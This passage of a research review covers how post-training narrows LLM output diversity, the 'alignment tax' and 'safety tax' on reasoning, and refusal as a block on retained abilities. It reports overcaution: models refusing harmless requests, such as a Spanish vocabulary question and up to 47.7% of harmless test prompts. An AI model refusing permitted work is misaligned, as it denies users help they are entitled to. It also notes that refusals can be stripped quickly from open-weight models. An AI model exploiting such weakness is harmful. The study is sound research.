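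The developers of Olmo 3 released its weights after every stage of post-training, so researchers can see where variety disappears. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested 13 such versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from maths to stories. It had each model answer every prompt 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage as a share of the base model's variety.

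| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety by imitating about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two other models. Instruct started from Think's weights and then trained on answers from more sources, which restored a median of 40% of the variety Think had lost. DPO removed more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Instruct had more left to lose. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but was less reliable, solving 50% to 61% of grade-school maths problems compared with Think's 93%.

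Some of this loss is welcome, because a model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing by measuring variety among correct answers alone. On a test of following format instructions, 83% of the loss remained among correct answers. The share was 57% to 64% in maths, but 38% and less than 10% on two sets of programming problems, where most of the lost variety had been errors.

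No such test of correctness exists for stories. Think and Instruct both lost about 63% of their variety in story writing, yet a language model judge rated their stories better than the base model's in more than 97% of pairs. Think's stories used a wider range of words than the base model's but were more alike in meaning. A user therefore gets a better story, but will notice the sameness after reading twenty. Switching off Think's reasoning made its stories slightly more varied but did not restore variety on most tasks, so the loss comes mainly from the model's weights rather than from reasoning before it answers.

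The largest single loss in the table came from training a model to imitate two reasoning models, a stage that uses no preference data. Karouzos and colleagues did not separate safety examples from the rest of the training data. A direct test would train the same model with and without its safety data and compare the variety of its answers. West and Potts, Jiang and colleagues, and Karouzos and colleagues did not run this test.

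### Why familiar answers win

Zhang and colleagues (2025), who proposed a technique called verbalized sampling, attribute part of the loss of diversity to raters' preferences. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary, raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this typicality bias and stresses that it comes from the data and not only from the training algorithm.

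The bias undoes a reassuring feature of the reweighting formula, in which equally rewarded answers keep their starting odds. Suppose raters add a small bonus for familiarity to the reward, equal to α times the logarithm of an answer's starting probability. The formula then gives

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality/β).

If a model starts out twice as likely to use the river metaphor as the equally good thief metaphor, and α is 0.1, raters choose the river about 52% of the time, a lean that nobody would notice. When β is 0.1, the exponent is 2, and training raises the river's odds from 2:1 to 4:1. When β is 0.01, the exponent is 11, and the odds become 2,048:1.

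This explanation fits the poetry contest, where readers recognised originality but didn't reward it. It also explains why the loss appears in jokes and metaphors that no safety rule covers, since raters bring the same taste to every kind of preference data. Safety comparisons made by people would reflect that taste too. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Think lost most of its variety before any preference training. The more likely cause of that loss is the narrow source of the examples.

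### How much variety a prompt brings back

Verbalized sampling is meant to avoid the bias without retraining. The user asks, for example, for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model that would otherwise tell the same joke every time has to produce others.

A later test suggests that most of the benefit of verbalized sampling comes from asking for a list of answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the technique with simply asking for many answers, on questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possibilities and the original verbalized-sampling prompt covered 77.6%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. With both prompts, the models could produce a wide range of answers that they rarely give when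 asked for one at a time.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead reworded the request. They told 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to think of the metaphor most language models would produce and then choose another. With the poet prompt, a model's answers varied in 66% more independent directions, by one measure. Among answers that could be sorted by idea, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the share of answers that could not be sorted roughly doubled. Schaeffer and colleagues did not assess the quality of the metaphors.

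Prompts can therefore recover much of the lost variety, which supports the view that much of the loss lies in models' default behaviour, but they don't recover all of it. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, had models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families write stories that begin "Once upon a time", and used another model to label features such as genre, location and the main character's name. Asking for several different stories at once made the post-trained models' stories more varied, but still clearly less varied than their base models' stories. The gap grew with model size, because larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger post-trained models mostly wrote less varied ones. The comparison covers the whole of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of safety data either.

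### Why variety matters for ability

Variety can decide how many problems a model solves. If it has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 30% chance of solving any problem on each try solves about 97% of problems within ten tries, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.7^10, or about 3%. A model that always repeats the same answer and is right on 40% of problems does better on the first try, but it stays at 40% however many tries it gets. The first model overtakes it by the second try, with 51% of problems solved.

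The example overstates the varied model's advantage in two ways. It assumes that something, such as a set of tests for a program, can recognise the right answer among the ten. It also assumes the same chance of success on every problem, which is rare in real models. If the average of 0.3 came from a chance of 0.6 on half the problems and none on the rest, ten tries would solve only about 50%.

Karouzos and colleagues found milder versions of the same pattern. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Think solved 87.7% on the first try and Instruct 81.2%, but with 16 tries Instruct led by 98.2% to 95.7%. On grade-school maths, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score by 24 points and Think's by 0.4, because Think's answers were nearly identical. However, Think was already right 93% of the time on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model. Given 16 tries,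 every version found a correct answer to at least 94% of the problems. Post-training had made an existing ability reliable but reduced the benefit of repeated attempts, which is a good trade-off for someone who asks only once.

Losing diversity is worse when the model's favourite answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to trigger common misconceptions, every model's majority answer was less accurate than its first choice.

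d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured the narrowing in problems with several correct solutions. Their tasks included colouring a graph so that neighbouring points differ, planning within constraints and writing short programs. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and measured the probability that two correct answers to the same problem were different solutions. It fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across three algorithms and five kinds of task. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way, and after one of the algorithms it did so on as few as 22.

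This doesn't necessarily contradict RL-Zero's 93%, because Karouzos and colleagues measured variety across all answers, including wrong ones, while d'Aliberti and colleagues counted different correct solutions. Safety played no part in the narrowing, because the training rewarded only correct answers.

Leading models give even less varied answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and was right all 1,024 times, but it gave only 1.16 different colourings per problem on average. On programming problems with several hundred possible solutions, 512 attempts produced between one and four different ones. This doesn't matter to someone who needs only one correct answer, but it means that asking again rarely produces an alternative. Combining the answers of two different models covered more solutions than either model did alone, so using several models is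 a partial remedy. The result also suggests that models don't all settle on the same solution.

### Training and decoding that keep variety

Developers can reduce the loss at several points. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct solution the model finds and keep training on all of them equally, however often the model found each one. This raised both accuracy and variety in all five kinds of task and at three model sizes. For preference training, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that favour rare, high-quality answers or reward novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

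Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, combine a base model with its post-trained version during writing, without changing the weights of either. With Llama 3 at 8 billion parameters, ten answers to an open-ended request fell on average into 8.13 groups of distinct meaning for the base model and 2.58 for the post-trained one, while a reward model scored their quality at 1.28 and 7.62 respectively. In one version of the method, the post-trained model supplies function words such as "and" or "if", which keep the style coherent. The base model supplies other words wherever it gives no single option a high probability, and the user can adjust how often that happens. The best version improved a combined measure of variety and quality by 21.3% over the strongest other method that needs no retraining. The method requires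 access to the base model, which most companies don't offer their customers, and letting a model without safety training choose some of the words could weaken refusals.

For pre-training, Springer and colleagues label each document with its topic, field, main action and the people or things in it, and train the model to write these labels before the text. Post-training then teaches the model to answer from a given set of labels, without training it to change which labels it writes. When a user asks for a story, the model first picks labels as varied as those it learned to write in pre-training, then uses its skill as an assistant to write a story that fits them. In the best cases, this reduced the loss of variety to a sixth of what ordinary fine-tuning caused. A 2.5-billion-parameter model recovered about 85% of the gap in story variety. The drawback is that a developer has to pre-train the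 model this way from the start.

They also found that more examples of ordinary fine-tuning made models less varied, whereas Skobelev and colleagues found that more examples bring variety to the right level. The two results are compatible because a model learns the variety of whatever data it imitates. Skobelev and colleagues measure how often two independent answers from a model match, and divide this by how often two people's answers match. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than people are. They prove that the difference between the two rates is at most the square root of the KL divergence from people's answers to the model's, so a model that imitates people closely enough must also match their variety.

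They then fine-tuned four small post-trained models on real answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four had started with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. On programming problems, the starting ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers and others less, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level. An experiment with small models and artificial languages showed that supervised fine-tuning on too little data can itself leave a model too varied or too narrow. The survey and programming results show that a post-trained model's narrowness need not be permanent, but they don't show how much of the restored variety was already in the models, since the new data supplied varied answers to learn from.

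## The alignment tax on general ability

A model can lose variety and still answer well when a user asks only once. The alignment tax is a loss in the answers themselves: general ability falls because of alignment or safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as the difference between two scores on the same tests:

alignment tax = score before safety training − score after safety training.

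If a model's score on a maths test drops from 70% to 66% after safety training, the alignment tax is 4 points. If the score rises to 71% instead, the tax is negative, and some researchers call the gain an alignment bonus.

The measured alignment tax depends on which model is used for comparison. Comparing an assistant with its base model measures how much all of post-training reduces ability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues start from assistants that have already had some safety training, so they measure the reduction from adding more. The score also doesn't show whether a model lost an ability or refused to answer.

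### How safety training affects unrelated tasks

Sun, Zhang and colleagues use gradients to describe how safety training can interfere with other tasks that depend on the same weights. The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Safety training moves the weights a small step, of size η, against the safety gradient. To a first approximation, the loss on general tasks then changes by

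−η × (g_general · g_safety).

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. General ability improves along with safety when the total is positive and gets worse when it is negative.

Suppose a model had only two weights, with loss gradients g_general = (1, 0) and g_safety = (−2, 3). At a learning rate of η = 0.01, one step of safety training lowers the safety loss by about 0.13 and raises the general loss by 0.02. Over thousands of steps, small rises like this can add up to a measurable alignment tax.

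The style of the safety data matters too. Developers often take refusals and safety reasoning from another model, whose phrasing differs from that of the model in training. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspect that this mismatch is the main cause of the alignment tax. Their idea fits how prediction training works. Text to which the model assigns a low probability produces large corrections even if only the wording is unusual, so the model changes a great deal to learn another model's style.

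Short reasoning in the safety examples can have a similar effect. A reasoning model solves hard problems by writing long chains of thought, and if every safety example contains only one sentence of thought, the model may learn to keep its reasoning short on everything. Sun, Zhang and colleagues add that poor data, badly chosen objectives, training settings and over-refusal can also lower scores, so interference is only part of the explanation.

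### Early measurements

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic discussed the alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their simplest method was a prompt, which left the weights unchanged. The prompt could make small models less capable, but its effects on large models were small and sometimes positive.

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer tax when they used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Scores fell on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They then added a term to the training objective that rewards the model for predicting pre-training text. This reversed much of the decline and worked better than a stronger KL penalty.

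In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found, in an RLHF study that came before constitutional AI, that the effect of RLHF on general ability depended on model size. It lowered their small models' scores on a wide range of tests. Their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it did.

Later work also found losses in small models. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used Anthropic's published preference data to train four models with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, fell by 25% on average, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. At least one preferred answer in the data is evasive rather than truthful. When a user asks what time of day is best for stealing from a convenience store, the assistant claims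 to be unfamiliar with the subject. But the same training made the models better at recognising immoral acts, reducing the share they missed from 56.8% to about 39%.

In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, a much larger model, the base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, and the RLHF-trained model averaged 74.0%. In 2024, Yong Lin and colleagues compared ways of reducing the tax in smaller models in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They got the best balance between alignment and general ability by simply averaging the weights from before and after RLHF.

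### Calibration

GPT-4's exam scores barely changed after post-training, but its calibration got worse. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. To measure calibration, researchers group answers by the model's confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, OpenAI reported an average gap of 0.7 percentage points for the base model and 7.4 after post-training.

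The reweighting formula suggests one way this can happen. Suppose that on a large group of questions, the base model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and A is right for 60% of the questions, but the model can't distinguish those from the rest. If training gives a reward of 1 for each right answer, the average reward is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. At β = 0.1, this gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.4. The model then gives A a probability of about 92%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

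In this example the old probability can be worked out from the new one, so the model has not lost the information about its own uncertainty. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Their RLHF-trained model was badly calibrated, but raising the temperature, which makes all the probabilities less extreme, largely fixed it. A chatbot user usually sees words rather than probabilities and can't apply that correction. Users who rely on the model to signal doubt therefore lose something useful, even if the information is still in the model. Neither study separates safety training from the rest of RLHF, and the arithmetic above involves no safety data.

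### The safety tax on reasoning models

Researchers found much larger losses when they applied safety training to reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that another team had made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models to reason at length. They fine-tuned it with five passes over 1,000 safety examples. With the shorter of their two datasets, this took ten minutes on eight high-end chips.

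That dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful questions with refusals and puts the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", before every refusal. The other, SafeChain, contains long reasoning that varies with the question. In one example, a user asks for classified details of FBI investigations. The reasoning covers why someone might ask, the relevant law and the harm a leak could do, and is followed by a polite refusal.

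To measure harm, Huang and colleagues gave each version 1,000 questions from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful prompts, and used a moderation model to count the harmful answers. They measured reasoning on AIME24 (30 problems from a US school maths competition), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 competition maths problems). All figures in the table are percentages.

| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
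|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the reasoning score by 31 points, more than reasoning training had added. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the reasoning score by 7 points. Nearly half of SafeChain's drop comes from AIME24, where the model solved 9 problems instead of 12, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

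Huang and colleagues also asked each version for the Spanish equivalent of the English "f word". The original model found it after long reasoning, and the moderation model labelled the answer as hate speech and offensive language. The SafeChain version wrongly concluded that no direct equivalent starts with *f*, perhaps because its reasoning had become worse. The DirectRefusal version declined to answer. Many people would consider this a harmless question about vocabulary, so some of the improvement in the harm score may not benefit users.

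The pattern varied with the model. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, using only GPQA to measure ability. DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8 points but the other model's by only 1. That other model had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, and SafeChain's reasoning also came from a DeepSeek-R1 model. Huang and colleagues suggest that the familiar style reduced the damage. SafeChain also had less effect on safety, reducing the share of harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

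Huang and colleagues conclude that there seems to be "an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety when developers train for one after the other. SafeChain's developers, however, had reported that their data improved reasoning on some tests. Huang's team used only supervised fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that reinforcement learning might give different results. Their safety data also contained only harmful questions. They did not mix in maths or ordinary requests, although OpenAI had used that kind of remedy three years earlier.

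Reasoning training also had a downside, raising the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. Interference between weights could explain some of this, but probably not all. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models, which let users switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Switching it on raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four model sizes tested, for example from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion parameters. The increase at the largest size could be due to chance.

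### Keeping safety updates away from other abilities

If conflicting gradients cause part of the tax, a developer can remove the conflict before each update. Sun, Zhang and colleagues do this by projection. They estimate the gradients for general ability from two sets of about 200 examples, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and subtract the part of the safety gradient that lies along those directions. In the two-weight example, this turns (−2, 3) into (0, 3). The step no longer affects the general loss, but it lowers the safety loss by 0.09 instead of 0.13. They recompute the directions every few steps because the gradients change as the weights do.

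They compared this method with older remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on safety data. StrongReject measures safety on harmful requests, IFEval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Version | StrongReject | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU |
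|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary safety training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 |
| Averaged with starting weights | 73.4 | 60.4 | 1.6 | 72.9 |
| General data mixed in | 73.2 | 56.9 | 3.5 | 70.9 |
| Small added matrices only (LoRA) | 100.0 | 29.4 | 0.0 | 64.8 |
| Projection | 97.1 | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 |

Ordinary safety training lowered the model's instruction-following score by 12 points but its MMLU score by little more than 1 point, so the model kept most of its exam knowledge. Averaging the weights and mixing in general data recovered some ability but lost much of the safety gain. Projection restored nearly all of the lost instruction-following while avoiding that loss of safety, though the MMLU score was lower than with ordinary safety training. Projection also took about an hour longer than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which took 1 hour 49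 minutes.

The recovery was less complete on Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary safety training lowered the model's IFEval score from 67.3% to 43.3%, and projection raised it only to 57.7%.

Projection protects the abilities for which the developer supplies examples. In a test with DPO alone, ordinary training lowered the Qwen model's SimpleQA score from 3.3% to 1.6%. Training that protected only the helpfulness direction left it at 1.9%, and training that protected only the truthfulness direction left it at 3.2%. The method offers limited reassurance to critics who worry about wisdom or originality, because a developer would first need examples that capture those qualities.

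### Rewriting the safety data

Xie and colleagues keep the training algorithm and change the data. They show the model each piece of safety reasoning and each refusal, ask it to restate the text in its own words, and train it on the restatement. If a restatement is too long or turns into commentary about the task, they use the original instead.

They tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model that Huang and colleagues used. Before safety training, it averaged 57.8% on four tests of reasoning and knowledge, and an average of 38.3% of its answers to three sets of harmful prompts were safe. The table shows both averages after safety training on each of three datasets.

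| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting DirectRefusal recovered about three-quarters of the loss in reasoning scores. Rewriting STAR-1 helped much less, and even the best result left the model 9 points below its starting average. Training the 32-billion-parameter version on DirectRefusal lowered its reasoning score from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original text and to 60.1% with the rewritten text.

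Xie and colleagues also varied the share of rewritten examples in a set of 600. As the share rose from none to all, the model's answers to maths problems became more like the starting model's, and its accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. In a separate experiment, accuracy fell to 16.4% as they increased the number of original examples to 600. The two experiments give different scores for what appears to be the same condition, 600 original examples with none rewritten, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

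The researchers found that models trained on the original text relied heavily on stock phrases, such as the DirectRefusal thought, and say this is why the models' answers to maths problems shared so few words with the starting model's. Some of the wrong answers may therefore have been refusals of ordinary maths questions. If so, the drop overstates how much mathematical ability the models lost.

### Rewarding safe reasoning

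*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason about safety. After a warm-up on 100 prompts, the model answers harmful requests, and GPT-4o grades whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the reasoning and answer avoid harmful content and agree with each other, and whether the answer offers useful advice beyond a refusal. The paper calls these rewards verifiable. GPT-4o follows written guidelines for each prompt, but its judgement is still less certain than a check of the final number in a maths problem.

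The same training also includes maths, programming and other tasks with checkable answers. When the safety gradient conflicts with the gradient from these tasks, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient. Unlike the projection that Sun, Zhang and colleagues use, it leaves the safety gradient unchanged when the two agree, so safety training can still improve reasoning.

Average scores on general ability changed little. A 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 44.0 to 92.8 in average safety score and fell from 65.5 to 64.8 in its average on five tests of maths, programming and knowledge. The general averages of the 1.5-billion and 14-billion versions rose by 1.5 and 0.5 points. Some individual scores changed more. The 7-billion model fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and the 14-billion model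 lost 3 points on MMLU. DeepSeek-R1 itself, with 671 billion parameters, fell from 86.6% to 85.3% on MMLU.

These figures don't isolate how much ability safety training alone removes, because the extra maths and programming practice could have made up for some of the loss. When Sun, Liu and colleagues left that practice out, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MATH-500, compared with 92.8% before training and 93.1% with the full method. Its LiveCodeBench score was 30.1%. The loss in maths was still far smaller than Huang and colleagues found with supervised fine-tuning on refusals.

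The 7-billion-parameter model's safety scores match those of a version that refused 47.7% of harmless test requests, up from 4.7% before training. Adding harmless requests to the training data reduced this to 22.3%, with slightly lower safety scores. The near-zero tax therefore seems to have been measured on a model that had become much less useful because it refused so many harmless requests.

Latif and colleagues used a simpler method that reduced general ability only slightly. They made 30 randomly altered copies of a model, scored the copies on harmful and harmless requests, and moved the weights towards the alterations that scored best, while a further term pulled the weights back towards their starting values. Training on only 30 prompts, half of them harmless, reduced the unsafe outputs of VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, from 15.4% to 9.9%. Its accuracy on 200 maths problems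 fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem. Without the pull towards the starting weights, accuracy was 91.5% and the unsafe rate was 13.8%. Each result comes from a single training run, and the safety gain is smaller than those of the other methods.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

In a real trade-off, a developer gives up ability in return for safety. Some of Huang and colleagues' own results don't fit this description. After training on SafeChain, LIMO-32B scored 8 points lower on GPQA, yet its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. This suggests a poor match between the data and the model more than a conflict between safety and ability.

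Similar gains in safety can also come with very different losses in ability. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, training s1.1-7B on STAR-1 lowered its MATH500 score from 81.4% to 54.3%. In Sun, Liu and colleagues' comparison, training the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the same dataset lowered its score only from 92.8% to 90.4%. The two teams may have trained differently, but both results could not occur if a given gain in safety always reduced reasoning ability by the same amount.

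In one run, the tax disappeared. Xie and colleagues froze the weights of s1.1-7B and trained only small added matrices on rewritten DirectRefusal data. Average safety rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and reasoning from 57.8% to 59.2%. Other researchers need to repeat this result, because the same procedure with the original data left average safety at 38.3%. The added matrices probably don't fully explain the result, since a similar technique, LoRA, gave the worst general scores in Sun, Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

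There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the trade-off is unavoidable. A model with 7 billion weights can change in 7 billion independent directions. Ruling out the few directions that harm a chosen set of abilities leaves plenty of others for learning safety. Sun, Liu and colleagues prove that, with their correction, no update harms the reasoning objective to a first approximation. What remains is a second-order error, which is at most

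(L/2) × the sum over all steps of (η² × squared length of the update direction),

where L limits how sharply the gradient of the reasoning objective can change. Smaller steps reduce this error, though training then needs more of them. The proof covers only the reasoning tasks in training, so a model could still get worse at something that nobody included.

Good evidence supports a weaker version of Huang and colleagues' claim, that safety training designed without regard to general ability often damages it, sometimes severely. Their experiment is best read as showing how training on a small, repetitive dataset can harm a reasoning model. Most of the later experiments also used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and companies train their products on far larger and more varied data.

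### Why high scores of released models don't settle the question

Sun, Liu and colleagues list MMLU scores of 85.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 84.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models scored this well after their companies' safety training, which rules out a general collapse of ability. But the alignment tax is the difference between a model's scores with and without safety training, and testing a released model gives only the first. A model that scores 85% might have scored 85% or 90% without the training.

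Comparing a new model with an older one can hide a loss from safety training. If better pre-training adds 10 points and safety training takes away 4, users see only a gain of 6. A test on which nearly every model gets full marks can't register a small loss. Companies may also train on problems like those in well-known tests, which can raise scores after safety training has lowered them. The standard tests also leave out much of what critics say has disappeared, such as blunt criticism.

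A more informative comparison would be between the released model and a helpful-only model, which developers train to follow instructions but not to refuse. Both have been through post-training, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of safety training on ability than comparing the released model with its base model does. None of the studies above makes this comparison for a leading commercial model. The two versions would need to be trained the same way in every other respect and take the same tests under the same conditions. If the helpful-only version then scored 90% and the released one 85%, researchers would still have to check how much of the gap came from refusals.

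## Refusal as a block on abilities the model keeps

Developers usually train models to refuse through supervised fine-tuning on examples of refusals, then reward refusals of harmful requests in preference training or reinforcement learning. Both steps act on the text the model writes, so neither penalises it for still being able to write a harmful answer. The model could learn to refuse by overwriting the relevant knowledge, but it could also learn to recognise a type of request and begin its reply with a refusal, which probably takes a much smaller change to the weights.

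### What refusal training changes inside a model

Two early studies found that fine-tuning tends to leave older abilities in place. In one of them, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with small networks whose abilities they had chosen. They took a network that could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some training strings, the second letter appeared a fixed number of times more than the first, so the network could keep counting the first letter and add that number. Fine-tuning usually added a thin adjustment of this kind, which Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, on top of the old ability. The old ability reappeared when they removed a few weights or trained the network for a few more steps. They found the same pattern in language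 models trained on simple children's stories.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a small model without assistant training. They located weights that push the model towards insults and obscenities, then used DPO to train the model to prefer inoffensive continuations. On 1,199 prompts known to provoke abuse, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while its predictions of ordinary text became only slightly worse. Training hardly changed the weights that promote abuse. Many tiny changes throughout the network kept the model's internal state away from the region that activates those weights, and the researchers could easily bring the abuse back. They concluded that training had bypassed the ability rather than removed it.

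*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later corrected part of this account. It set the activity of toxic neurons in several pre-trained models to the level found after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the effect comes from elsewhere in the network. The finding changes the explanation of how the bypass works, but it doesn't show that the models lost the ability to produce toxic text.

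GPT-2 doesn't refuse requests, so neither result applies directly to refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined three assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal state at the end of the user's request and again just before the reply, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn. The states clustered by whether the request was harmful at the first point, and by whether the model was going to refuse at the second. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused mostly fell in the harmless cluster and then in the refusal cluster, which means the models refused them despite representing them as harmless.

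Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two signals had separate effects. They gave the model harmless requests, such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", and asked whether each could cause harm. The model normally answered no. It tended to answer yes when they shifted its internal state in the direction that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but it still answered no when they shifted it in the direction associated with refusal. Researchers can therefore push a model towards refusing a request without changing its assessment of that request.

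*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar separation between refusal and moral judgement. In an Olmo model, moral judgement drew on a range of internal features, while refusal depended on little beyond a single measure of harm. The refusal signal overlapped very little with the moral features and had only a weak precursor before post-training. Post-training therefore seems to have added a largely new refusal signal to a model that already had the underlying understanding. This fits the earlier experiment in which retraining only the last layer of Llama 2 was enough to make it refuse harmful questions.

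The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reported that people can quickly and cheaply remove refusals from open-weight models, which anyone can download. If a model then correctly answers a question it used to refuse, safety training cannot have erased the knowledge.

Refusal training mostly blocks abilities rather than removing them. Critics are right that ordinary users lose access to things the model can do, but "lobotomy" implies damage that these experiments did not find. The training may still have side effects, since crude refusal data can lower reasoning scores on unrelated tasks. For dangerous knowledge, blocking is also a weaker protection than erasure, because the knowledge stays in the model.

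### Why models refuse harmless requests

Few people lose anything when a model refuses to help with a chemical attack. Refusal does harm mainly when the model turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. Suppose the training data pairs "Help me write an email that tricks my colleague into sharing her password" with a refusal. The model should associate the refusal with the trick, but may also associate refusal with writing an email to a colleague. When the researchers removed the harmful parts of such requests, models often still refused what was left. The more the researchers reworded the remaining text, the less often models refused it. Models were also more likely to refuse ordinary requests whose internal representations were close to those of the remaining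 text.

Tests of over-refusal use prompts that sound alarming but are safe to answer. The question about killing the lights is typical, because only the word "kill" suggests danger. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, contains 250 handwritten safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so a model can't do well by answering everything. OR-Bench, from 2024, uses one language model to rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound suspicious, and other models to check that the results are safe. Its hard subset contains prompts that several leading models of the time refused.

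### How often current models over-refuse

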